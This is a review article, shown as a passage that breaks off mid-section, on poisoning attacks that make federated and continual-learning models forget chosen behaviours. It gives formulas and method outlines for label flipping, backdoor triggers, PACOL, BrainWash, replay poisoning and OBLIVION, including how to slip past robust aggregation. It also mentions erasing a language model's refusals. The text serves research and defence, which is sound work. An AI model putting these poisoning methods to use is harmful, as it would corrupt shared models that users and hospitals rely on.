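# Poisoning that makes a federated model forget chosen behaviours

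## What is federated learning, and why does a shared model forget?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a company, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where useful data are plentiful and often too private to upload. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's assistant Siri and a reinsurance risk service at the Chinese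 bank WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot easily check whether a participant trained honestly. Researchers call a deliberately harmful contribution poisoning. Some poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on everything. A more selective attacker makes the model lose one thing it had learned (the target behaviour), such as the ability to recognise a class of images, its accuracy for one group of users, or a language model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Everything else the model does is called the retained behaviours. In targeted forgetting, an attacker makes the model lose the target behaviour while it mostly keeps the retained behaviours.

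Such an attacker exploits a weakness that federated models already have. When participants' data differ a lot, these models forget classes and relearn them during ordinary training, even when every participant is honest. The attack causes forgetting through the same arithmetic.

### One round of federated averaging

The literature calls the participants clients, the shared model the global model, and the change in weights that a client sends back its update. In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced and that later work still uses as its baseline, one round goes like this:

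1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global weights, w(t).
2. Each selected client starts from those weights and trains on its own data for a fixed number of passes.
3. The client subtracts w(t) from the weights it ended with. The difference is its update, which it returns.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old weights.

In symbols:

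w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ p_k × update_k

The sum runs over the clients selected in that round, and p_k is client k's share of their training examples, so the shares add up to 1. A client with 600 examples, in a round whose clients hold 6,000 between them, has p_k = 0.1. (In the original pseudo-code the clients return their full weights and the server averages those, which comes to the same thing.)

Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting points and got a bad model when they averaged them. When both networks had the same starting point, the average had a lower loss than either network alone. In each federated round, every client starts from the same weights, which is a large part of why the method works. Long local training on very different data makes the clients' weights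 diverge again.

Step 1 leaves most clients out of each round. A phone typically takes part only while charging on an unmetered connection, and McMahan and colleagues remark that speakers of American and British English will probably plug in their phones at different times. A whole group of users can therefore be missing from a round for reasons unrelated to the model.

The clients' data also differ. If someone dealt out all the training examples at random, each client's loss would on average equal the loss on the whole collection. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients have non-IID data, and some lack whole classes. Experimenters usually imitate this by dividing up a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the division more uneven. In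 one random split at α = 0.1 in *FedReason* (2026), a study that uses language models to guide aggregation, a single client held almost all the images of one class.

### Poisoned updates and robust aggregation rules

A dishonest client can attack the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training examples and then trains as usual. The simplest version flips labels, so that pictures of fish are labelled "dog". In model poisoning, it alters the update directly, for instance by reversing its sign.

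A weighted average gives very little protection against model poisoning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client that knows the other updates can make the average come out as any vector at all. The client works out what the others add up to, subtracts that from the result it wants, and divides by its own weight. A server can respond by replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule, a formula that limits the influence of outliers. Three are standard:

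- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's update and discards the rest. With n clients of whom f may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n.
- The coordinate-wise median takes each weight separately and uses the median of the clients' values for it.
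- The trimmed mean also takes each weight separately, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values, and averages what remains. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both this rule and the median.

Federated data usually violate an assumption behind the proofs for all three. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume that every machine's data come from a single source. With non-IID clients, honest updates vary widely, and Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, point out that poisoned updates can then pass for honest ones. For forgetting, the opposite error of treating an honest update as poisoned matters at least as much. If only one client holds a class, its update may be unlike all the others, and a rule that limits outliers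 will limit that client too.

### Why honest training can erase a class

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's sharp loss of something it had learned, caused by further training on other data. The idea comes from continual learning, which trains one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve its performance on earlier ones. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) argues that federated rounds resemble such a sequence, since each round's clients bring a different mix of data.

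A little calculus shows the mechanism. Write L for the model's loss on the target class, and g for the gradient of L at the current weights, the direction in which L rises fastest. A small change d in the weights changes L by about g · d, the dot product of the two vectors. In a federated round d is the averaged update, so

change in L ≈ g · (Σ p_k × update_k) = Σ p_k × (g · update_k)

The right-hand side gives each client a number, which is negative if the client's update lowers the target loss and positive if the update raises it. To first order, the model gets better at the class in that round if the weighted average of these numbers is negative, and worse if it is positive.

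If a client takes a single gradient step with learning rate η, its update is −η times the gradient of its own loss. That gradient is roughly an average of each class's gradient, weighted by how common the class is in the client's data (*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, 2025). A client that holds only the target class contributes −η|g|², which is never positive. For a client without the target class, the effect depends on the angle between g and the gradients of the classes it does hold. The update does no harm at 90 degrees, but beyond that it raises the target loss, even though nobody intended it to. This happens easily in a classifier because the scores for the classes compete. Training on cats and dogs lowers the score for "ship" on every training picture, and some features of those pictures also occur in pictures of ships.

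Measurements suggest that such opposition is common but fairly mild. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* tracked class gradients in a small network learning to distinguish three species of iris, and the angles between them often exceeded 90 degrees, but this was a toy problem and the training was not federated. *MLFCIL* (2026) studies a closer case, federated training on satellites that must learn new classes over time. The gradient for learning new classes opposed the gradient for keeping old ones in 62% of training steps during the first round of the second task, and in 71% during the first round of the third. Over all steps, however, the cosine between the two gradients averaged only −0.12, where −1 would mean complete opposition. Lee and colleagues assume for one of their theorems that class gradients are orthogonal. This is probably best read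 as a mathematical convenience, because if it were true, a client that lacked a class would do no first-order harm to that class.

The formula describes small steps, but federated steps are often large. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, split the measured change in a client's loss into a first-order prediction and two errors. One error is the curvature that any first-order formula leaves out. The other arises because the server cannot observe a client's gradient and uses the client's update in its place. After one pass over the local data, the update was tens to hundreds of times longer than the gradient. The two also diverged in direction, with the median cosine between them on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 falling from 0.85 in round 1 to 0.28 in round 60. Only the sign of the prediction was still informative, so the dot product explains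 well why the model gets worse on a class but is a poor predictor of how much worse.

### An illustration with ten clients

In this invented example, ten clients have equal weight. One of them, the holder, has all the data for the target class, and its update lowers the target loss by 1.0. The other nine have no data for that class, and each of their updates raises the target loss by 0.05.

| Who takes part | Calculation | Change in target loss |
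|---|---|---|
| All ten, all honest | (−1.0 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 | −0.055 |
| The nine without the class | (9 × 0.05) / 9 | +0.05 |
| All ten, one of the nine malicious at +0.8 | (−1.0 + 8 × 0.05 + 0.8) / 10 | +0.02 |

When every client takes part honestly, the model still improves on the class, though the nine bystanders cancel 45% of the holder's pull. When the holder is absent, the loss rises even without an attacker. With one malicious client, the loss rises even though the holder takes part, so the model is forgetting the class. The malicious client does not have to push as hard as the holder, because the eight honest bystanders already push the same way as the attack. Any value above +0.6 is enough. At +0.5, the average would be −0.01, and the attack would slow the learning of the class without reversing it.

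The holder's share of the data matters as much as whether it takes part. If the holder has weight p and the other figures stay the same, the average change is −p + 0.05 × (1 − p), which is positive when p is below about 4.8%. On these numbers, if only one hospital treats a rare disease and it supplies 3% of the records, the global model would get worse at that disease even in rounds where the hospital takes part.

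Robust rules can make things worse for the holder. Suppose the ten honest figures are proposed changes to a single weight, and increasing that weight raises the target loss. The plain average is −0.055. The median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both +0.05. Krum, set to expect one malicious client, picks one of the nine identical proposals, which is also +0.05. All three rules treat the honest holder as the outlier, so the result is the same as if the holder had not taken part.

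In practice, contributions change from round to round. As the target loss rises, the holder's gradient generally grows, which makes its next update larger, so the class can recover quickly once the holder participates again. We would therefore expect accuracy on scarce classes to jump up and down.

### What experiments with honest clients have found

A shared model does forget during federated training. Lee and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and ran federated averaging for 200 rounds with ten clients in each. They scored forgetting as the gap between a class's best accuracy in any earlier round and its final accuracy, averaged over the classes. At α = 0.5 the score was 0.28, and the final model classified 62.53% of test images correctly. At α = 0.05 the score was 0.71 and accuracy was 28.24%, so accuracy on a class ended, on average, 71 percentage points below its earlier peak.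 The score is biased upward because it compares a single final reading with the best of 199, so a class whose accuracy only fluctuates between rounds will score high. But Lee and colleagues also found that, after local training within a round, a client's model did well on the classes common in its own data and much worse on the rest, and that averaging the clients' models did not restore what they had lost.

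Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, found that averaging was a second source of forgetting, because the new global model sometimes did worse on a class than the client models that went into it. They proposed a score for each round that counts only drops in per-class accuracy. If one class out of ten drops from 70% to 30% while another rises from 30% to 70%, average accuracy doesn't change, but the score is 0.04. In their experiments, distillation (training a model to reproduce an earlier model's outputs) reduced forgetting effectively only when they applied it on both the clients and the server.

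Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, simulated a handful of organisations training together for 20 rounds and let the one with the most data take part in only two of them. The global model's performance spiked during those two rounds and fell back to its earlier level within the next few. The final model was best when the two rounds came last. When they came at the start or in the middle, the model had largely lost what it learned from that organisation by the end of training.

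A shared model can also forget when no client is absent. Gwardys and colleagues had all 20 clients take part in every round on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. At selected rounds, they checked how a plain averaged step would change each client's own training loss, and found that it would have raised the loss for 7.92 of the 20 clients on average. However, the amount of disagreement between updates is not a reliable guide to the damage. They also tested an aggregation method that removes first-order conflict among the updates, and it brought no detectable gain in accuracy in the split where clients conflicted most, in which no two clients shared a class.

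Forgetting can also come from the order of training or from changes in clients' data over time, and either can confound an experiment. In split federated learning, the server trains the upper part of the model on one client's data after another. Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* that the model did better on the classes that came last in the sequence. In *FlashbackCL*, Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026) separate the loss due to drift in the data from the loss due to differences between clients by testing the model on a fixed sample from each earlier phase of training. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, an extension of Flashback that relied mainly on replaying stored examples cut the drift-related loss by up to 68%.

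Uneven data do not always lead to forgetting. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) started from a pretrained model and had ten clients train only its last layer. Some clients lacked up to three of the ten classes. Over 50 rounds, accuracy on 5,000 test images went from 97.66% to 97.64%, a difference of one image. The gaps in the data were mild and most of the weights were frozen, which left little room for interference. Some apparent forgetting may also be slow learning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, concludes that uneven labels mainly slow training and that they affect final accuracy when the number of rounds is limited. The severe results above come from small networks trained from scratch on very uneven splits, and it is less clear how far they apply to large pretrained models. Some classes are also much easier to lose than others.

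### Targeted forgetting, backdoors and untargeted poisoning

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, so anyone who tests the model can easily see the damage. Targeted forgetting leaves the other behaviours intact, so overall accuracy may barely change. If a model used to get one class right 90% of the time and forgets it completely, its overall accuracy on a balanced test with 100 classes falls by 0.9 percentage points.

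In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead teaches the model a new response to a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Sameera K. M. and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that gives the correct label for a clean input X and the attacker's label for X + Δ, where Δ is the trigger. An owner who tests such a model on ordinary pictures of ships will find that it recognises them. After targeted forgetting, the model fails on ordinary ships even without a trigger, so users run into the failure without any further action by the attacker.

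Label flipping is a borderline case of forgetting. Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe attacks that aim to make the model classify every fish as one particular wrong class, and call them semi-targeted. If the model recognised fish before the attack and no longer does, it has forgotten the class, whatever label it now gives them. An attacker who only wants the model to forget has more freedom, because any wrong label will do.

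A federated model can also forget backdoors, so an attack may not last. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a naive backdoor fails because averaging cancels most of it and the joint model soon forgets the rest. The paper's attack therefore scales up the malicious client's weights so that they survive the averaging. An attacker who wants the model to forget a class faces a similar problem, because honest clients with examples of that class teach it again whenever they take part. Where such clients are rare or seldom selected, this relearning is weak, and updates from clients without the class may even help the attacker.

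### How to measure the damage

Two numbers describe a targeted attack, and both need a comparison run without an attacker:

- drop on the target behaviour = target performance in the clean run − target performance in the attacked run
- drop on the retained behaviours = performance on everything else in the clean run − the same in the attacked run

For a class of images, the natural measure of forgetting is recall, the share of that class's examples that the model classifies correctly. Suppose that recall on ships is 84% in the clean run and 22% in the attacked run, while average recall on the other nine classes is 80% and 79%. Recall fell by 62 points on ships and by one point on the other classes, so the forgetting is targeted. If the other classes had also fallen by 50 points, the attack would have been closer to untargeted poisoning. If the target is a group of users, the model can be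 tested on that group's data. *FedKPer* (2026), a study of medical federated learning, does something similar when it evaluates the global model on the test sets of clients from earlier rounds.

The attacked run should be compared with a clean run in which the malicious client trains honestly, with the same random seed and the same clients selected in each round. Comparing recall before and after the attack within a single run is not enough, because recall on a scarce class can collapse without an attack. A third run that leaves the client out is also useful. If the attacker held much of the data for that class, withholding it does some damage by itself, and the third run shows how much.

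Even paired runs need care, because Gwardys and colleagues found that a fixed seed does not make training on graphics processors repeatable. The order in which client replies arrive affects the rounding in the sums, so they had to fix that order by hand. They warn that effects below one percentage point are smaller than several such artefacts. Lopsided splits add far more variation. In *FedReason*, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 varied so much from seed to seed that three seeds could reveal only large effects. A drop of 62 points on one class would still stand out, but the claim that the other classes lost only one point is much harder to establish.

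The test data must also contain the target behaviour, which can be hard to ensure when clients do the testing. On CIFAR-10, Stricker and colleagues got a higher score when they left the missing participant's data out of the evaluation than when they included it, because that data contained the examples on which the model had become worse.

Finally, a model can forget only what it had learned. Suppose the attacker is active from the first round and recall on ships never exceeds 5%, against 84% in the clean run. The drop on the target is at least 79 points, more than in the earlier example, but the model has forgotten almost nothing because the attacker prevented it from learning the class. The peak-to-final score of Lee and colleagues reflects this difference, since a class that peaks at 5% can lose at most 0.05. A claim of forgetting should therefore report both drops and the attacked run's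 performance on the target behaviour just before the attack began.

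## How can poisoned data make a single learner forget one chosen task?

Most experiments on making a model forget one chosen task come from continual learning with a single learner, which usually has no access to the data of earlier tasks. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data of a later task. There are no other clients, so these experiments show what poison can do when averaging doesn't dilute it. In most of them, the model has finished learning the target task before the attack begins, so a later drop in performance on that task cannot be a failure to learn it.

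Many of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. Rotation MNIST turns the images by a different angle for each task.

### How elastic weight consolidation protects old tasks

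Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, is the usual victim. While the model learns a new task, EWC adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to an old one:

total loss = loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) × I_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task, I_i is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some papers write λ instead of λ/2, which only rescales the constant. EWC estimates I_i as the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, measured when training on the old task ends. Suppose λ is 2, one weight has importance 10, another has importance 0.1, and both move by 0.5. The first move adds 2.5 to the loss and the second adds 0.025, so training mostly adapts the model through the second weight.

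The penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits how far weights move, regardless of what the model is learning from the new data. Poisoned data can still cause forgetting by changing weights with low importance, or by producing gradients large enough to outweigh the penalty on important ones. EWC also protects whatever the model has already learned from poisoned data.

The experiments also include two other kinds of learner. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same form of penalty but estimates importance differently. Generative replay trains a second network to imitate old examples and mixes these imitations into the data for each new task.

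### Triggers planted in later tasks

The attack that needs the least access during training uses only some of a later task's training data, but the attacker must also be able to alter test images. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) tried it against EWC in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They took 1% of a later task's training images, put a 3 × 3 grey square in the bottom right corner of each, and gave them a false label, which was always "0" on permuted MNIST.

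In one scenario, only the last of the five tasks contained poison. Accuracy on task 1 was 98.05% on clean test images. It fell to 96.70% when the attacker tagged a tenth of the images with the square, 94.79% with a quarter tagged, and 91.36% with half tagged. All three results are consistent with a model that still classifies about 85% of tagged images correctly, so tagging every image would presumably have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points. When the attacker poisoned all four later tasks, accuracy with half the images tagged fell to 68.64%.

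This is a backdoor, which differs from plain forgetting because the model could still do task 1. On clean images, it scored slightly higher than a model trained without poison, which reached 97.79%. There is slight evidence of real forgetting on Split MNIST, where poison in the last task lowered clean accuracy on task 1 from 98.11% to 96.36%. But clean accuracy rose slightly when the attacker poisoned two or four tasks, so the fall may well be noise.

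The damage to other tasks looks small. When only the last task was poisoned, the other four tasks of permuted MNIST lost 0.3 to 1.6 points. However, Umer and colleagues tested those tasks without the square. The square would presumably work there too, since the model learned it from images of a later task. Task 1 is the target only because the attacker adds the square to its test images, and the attacker could have added it to another task's images instead.

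In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the square with a frame too faint for people to see, raising black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. They again poisoned 1% of the data in tasks 2 to 5, and this time added the frame to every task-1 test image except the zeros. With EWC on rotation MNIST, accuracy on task 1 fell from 88.17% to 9.67%, while accuracy on the other tasks changed by 0.1 points or less. The remaining accuracy on task 1 comes from the unframed zeros, for which "0" is the right answer.

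Generative replay keeps training the model on generated examples of task 1, so the attacker also needs some task-1 images, which it tags, mislabels and adds to the training data for later tasks. With that change, accuracy on task 1 fell from 95.53% to 11.61%. When the learner also had to identify which task a digit came from, accuracy on one of the other tasks fell by about 3 percentage points. Umer and Polikar give no accuracy for clean task-1 images after poisoning, so their results don't show whether the model forgot anything in the ordinary sense. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, by Guo, Kumar and Tourani, later introduced two backdoors meant to survive repeated updates.

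### Forgetting that shows on ordinary test images

To make the model fail on unaltered images, an attacker can add label-flipped examples of the target task to a later task. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, take this attack as their starting point. One training step then becomes

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(new task) − η × ∇L(old images, wrong labels)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The last term moves the weights towards wrong answers on the target task. But pictures from an old task with wrong labels are conspicuous in the data for a new one.

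PACOL, short for Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learners, produces nearly the same push from images that belong to the new task and keep their correct labels. It looks for small changes to those images such that

∇L(altered new images, correct labels) ≈ ∇L(old images, wrong labels)

The attacker adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit per pixel, to reduce the distance between the two gradients. It then updates its copy of the model on the altered images and repeats the adjustment, so that the poison keeps working as the weights change. The strongest version of the attack needs the victim's current weights and the target task's data. Weaker versions use a substitute model that the attacker trains on similar data.

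Liu and Ditzler chose task 1 as the target and poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data in tasks 4 and 5. The table shows their results at 3%, using the strongest version of PACOL. Each cell lists the fall on task 1, then the largest fall on any other task, in percentage points. Split SVHN, made from photographs of house numbers, and split CIFAR-10 also have two classes per task.

| Dataset and learner | PACOL: target / worst other | Label flipping: target / worst other |
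|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST, EWC | 5.0 / 3.6 | 22.1 / 2.6 |
| Rotation MNIST, SI | 5.1 / 2.2 | 25.0 / 3.4 |
| Rotation MNIST, generative replay | 8.5 / 3.9 | 70.9 / 10.0 |
| Split MNIST, generative replay | 19.1 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 1.5 |
| Split SVHN, generative replay | 6.0 / 6.0 | 50.9 / 6.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10, generative replay | 2.0 / 3.3 | 6.4 / 2.1 |

Label flipping gives the clearest evidence of targeted forgetting. On split MNIST, it cut task 1 accuracy from 87.12% to 8.90% and had little effect on the other tasks. PACOL also worked well on split MNIST, but task 2 lost as much accuracy as the target task on split SVHN, and more than the target on split CIFAR-10. The split CIFAR-10 result casts the most doubt on any claim that the method generalises, because even label flipping had little effect there.

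The comparison is slightly biased against the attacks, since the worst of four noisy results will tend to look bad. Without poison, the 95% interval for task 2 of split SVHN was almost 5 points either way. On the same dataset, PACOL with 5% poison lowered the score on task 1 by 11.2 points and on no other task by more than 0.6. Even so, a fall of 5 points on the target task and 3.6 on another is weak evidence that an attack affected only its target.

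PACOL is harder to detect than label flipping but does much less damage. In a test on rotated zeros and ones, Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the data and let a filter remove the 5% of images farthest from the average of their class. The filter caught 98% of the label-flipped images and 8% of PACOL's.

Han and colleagues also targeted a single chosen task, testing their attack against learners using EWC and SI on variants of MNIST. They reported unstable results for the non-targeted tasks on split MNIST. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) list this attack among those that require access to both the trained model and data from several tasks.

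### BrainWash and the loss of all earlier tasks

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage attack that aims to damage every earlier task at once. The attacker has the victim's current weights and the data for the next task, but has no old data and does not know which continual-learning method the victim uses.

The attacker doesn't have the old training data, so it first reconstructs an approximation from the model. It starts with arbitrary images and adjusts them until the model assigns them to a chosen old class. Extra terms in the search favour smooth images and images whose internal statistics match those the network stored during training.

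The attacker then solves a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level imitates the victim and trains the model on the new task with a certain pattern of noise added to the images. The outer level changes the noise so that the model coming out of the inner level has the highest possible loss on the reconstructed old data:

choose noise δ to maximise Σ L(old task t; θ(δ)), where θ(δ) minimises L(new task + δ)

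The sum runs over all earlier tasks, and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. Following the whole inner training run would take too much computation, so Abbasi and colleagues approximate it with a single gradient step. A "reckless" attacker uses this objective unchanged. A "cautious" one subtracts a multiple of the loss on the clean new task, so that the attack is less noticeable to a victim who checks the new task.

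The experiments tested five regularisation-based learners on CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and tinyImageNet, each split into 10 or 20 tasks learned in sequence, with every image of the last task poisoned. With EWC on CIFAR-100, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.2 points by the end of clean training. At ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the reckless attack increased that drop to 29.1 points and the cautious attack to 24.7. Accuracy on the last task fell from 68.3% to 25.5% under the reckless attack and to 42.2% under the cautious one, so even the cautious attack left obvious damage.

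Random noise of the same size raised the loss on earlier tasks to 12.2 points, so 7 of the 24 extra points under the reckless attack could come from noise alone. At ε = 0.1, random noise did not affect earlier tasks, but the reckless attack still raised their loss to 12.6 points. The optimisation therefore matters, but much of the effect at ε = 0.3 depends on heavy noise.

The reconstructions worked about as well as the real data. In one test on CIFAR-100, the attack caused 28.8 points of forgetting with the reconstructions and 28.2 with the actual old images. Cruder reconstructions, made without the extra terms, still caused 23.6 points. A larger λ in EWC weakened the attack only slightly and made the model worse overall. The 2024 conference version of *BrainWash* reports that learners with memory replay are also vulnerable.

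In BrainWash, Abbasi and colleagues report only the average loss over earlier tasks, which could hide large differences between them, so the paper doesn't show that an attacker can single out one task. An attacker could easily write a targeted version whose outer objective raises the loss on one old task and penalises losses on the others. It is uncertain whether the search would find noise that harms only the chosen task, because PACOL often damaged a second one.

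### Poisoning the replayed memories

An attacker can also corrupt the generator that is supposed to prevent forgetting. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, do this while the model is still learning the task that it will later forget. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker gives some training images a wrong label and a faint trigger, with a different trigger for each image.
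2. The classifier ties the wrong labels to the triggers, so it still does well on clean images and the victim sees nothing unusual.
3. The generator trains on the same data. It copies the wrong labels but mostly fails to copy triggers that vary from image to image.
4. During the next task, the classifier trains on replayed images that have wrong labels and no working trigger. It then begins to misclassify ordinary images of the old task.

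A fixed white square would not work as the trigger, because the generator reproduces it. When Kang and colleagues instead put image-specific triggers on 90% of the training images, only about 40% of the generated images carried one.

In the split MNIST experiment, 25% of each task's images had a trigger and a wrong label. Another 15% had a trigger made for a different image and kept the right label, so that each trigger would work only on its own image. Accuracy on a task was close to 100% while the model was learning it, and fell to around 25% after the model moved on to other tasks. On split CIFAR-10 it fell to 0%. The test images had no triggers, so the model had forgotten how to classify ordinary images from the task.

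The attack needs far more poison than the 1% used in the trigger experiments. Results with only 5% of images mislabelled are hard to interpret, because accuracy on past tasks stayed above 70% in one experiment but dropped to 35% in another. The attacker in the second experiment had less information, since its substitute classifier had a different architecture from the victim's, so one would expect it to do less damage, not more.

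Kang and colleagues poisoned every task in turn, which left no unpoisoned task for comparison. An attacker who wanted the model to forget only one task could presumably poison just that task's data. But the wrong labels come from other classes, and the model's later confusion could spread to those classes.

### What theory proves about attack and defence

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a learner with an EWC-like penalty can still converge to the right model under attack. The penalty is ½‖w − w(t−1)‖², where the norm is weighted by a matrix H_t that the defender chooses. The attacker chooses the poison for each task.

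They classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T, and infrequent if K stays below a constant. It is unbounded if the size of the poison in each attack grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the poison pushes the data in a consistent direction, so the poison does not average out to zero.

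| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No convergence guarantee is possible for some problems |
| Frequent, unbounded, not shifted | No convergence guarantee is possible for some problems |
| Infrequent, even if unbounded and shifted | The error shrinks in proportion to K²/T |
| Frequent, bounded, not shifted | The error shrinks to zero in a special case |

The impossibility result covers every choice of H_t and holds even when all tasks have the same distribution. When an attacker shifts many tasks, the learner cannot distinguish the poison from a real change in the data. No penalty of this form can therefore guarantee protection against every frequent attack, though some of these attacks may still fail.

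For infrequent attacks, the defence computes a score from the last two changes in the weights, cancelling the influence of earlier tasks. If the score is too high, the learner discards both changes. The error bound grows with the square of the number of poisoned tasks, so if that number doubles, the learner needs four times as many tasks for the same guarantee. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the score detected every attack.

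The convergence proofs apply only to linear regression in which a single true model fits every task and the attacker changes nothing but the labels. The K²/T result also requires that every direction in the data appear in a constant fraction of the tasks. Hu and Duan derive the rate for frequent bounded attacks only in a stationary special case.

The theorems also measure total error, so they reveal little about targeted forgetting. If the learner converges to the one true model, it does well on every task, including the targeted one. If it doesn't converge, the theorems don't show whether the damage falls on one task or on all of them.

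### Which assumptions fail in a federation

In a federation, the attacker's update is averaged with those of the other clients. If ten clients have equal weight and one poisons 1% of its data, 0.1% of the data in that round is poisoned, a tenth of Liu and Ditzler's lowest dose. But a malicious client can poison all of its own data, which raises the share to 10%, twice their highest dose. With a thousand equal clients in the round, poisoning all of one client's data raises the share to only 0.1%. A malicious client can also alter its update directly.

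The closest evidence on dilution comes from Pawlak and colleagues, who corrupted part of CIFAR-10 with ordinary image distortions such as blur. The corruption did not affect the clean classes when the model trained on all classes together, but when the same data arrived as one task in a sequence, accuracy fell on both earlier and later tasks. Federated learning combines the two arrangements, since clients train in parallel within a round and the rounds follow one another. An attack should therefore do more damage in rounds where no honest client holds the target class.

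A continual learner without replay never sees task 1 again, whereas honest clients in a federation can retrain the model on what it lost. Most of these experiments measure forgetting soon after the last poisoned task. Plain federated averaging has no EWC penalty, so results from attacks on EWC do not carry over directly, although some federated attacks use EWC's importance estimates to decide which weights to change.

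BrainWash and the strongest version of PACOL both need the victim's current weights, which are hard to get for an outsider who only supplies data. Access is easier in a federation, because the server sends the weights to every client it selects. However, a client cannot see the other clients' data. BrainWash's inner level predicts the weights after training, and in a federation those depend on updates that the attacker usually cannot see.

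Hu and Duan's assumption of one true model fails when clients' data differ so much that no single model suits them all. Their condition on the data can also fail if the only client with a rare class takes part a few times and then leaves. A malicious client that pushes in the same direction in a fixed share of rounds resembles their frequent, shifted attack, for which they prove that no penalty can guarantee convergence. That proof doesn't settle the federated case, though, because the server can compare many simultaneous updates before combining them, while a single learner has only its own history to check against.

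## Can dishonest clients cause forgetting in a federated model?

Dishonest clients can badly damage a federated model, and researchers have built several attacks around the idea of forgetting, but there is much less evidence that the damage is forgetting. The two best-known attacks are OBLIVION and BadSampler. Their papers define both as untargeted, since they aim to lower accuracy on every input. A bachelor's thesis describes an attack on earlier tasks, but it reports accuracy only over all the tasks so far, not on the earlier tasks separately.

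A model can forget only what it has learned, so an attack that merely stops it from learning does not cause forgetting. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026), which studies a single continual learner, uses the term "learning blockers" for poisoned data that make the current task or a later one harder to learn. Experimenters have to track accuracy over time to distinguish forgetting from blocked learning. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026), which studies federated models that learn new classes in stages, tracks accuracy for each client and task, and subtracts the final accuracy from the best accuracy since the client first encountered the task.

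### OBLIVION and the most important weights

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OBLIVION*, take the importance scores of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which normally protect old knowledge, and use them to choose which weights to disturb. OBLIVION is an add-on to existing model-poisoning attacks. In these, the malicious clients estimate the average honest update by training on their own data, and then add a disturbance:

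malicious update = estimated honest update + γ × disturbance

A larger γ does more damage but makes a robust aggregation rule more likely to discard the update, so the attacker can change the weights only by a limited total amount. A network can have millions of weights, and spreading that change evenly across them would alter each one very little.

The case for concentrating the disturbance comes from the curvature of the loss. Near the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change d_i in each weight raises the loss by about

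increase in loss ≈ ½ Σ I_i × d_i²

if we ignore interactions between weights. Here I_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i, which Zhang and colleagues use as its importance. (EWC's squared derivative estimates the same quantity, on average, when the model fits its data well.) Their toy example has five weights with importance 10, 3, 8, 15 and 2. If the squared changes may add up to 1, an even spread raises the loss by 3.8. Splitting the same budget between the two most important weights raises it by 6.25.

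The full attack has four steps:

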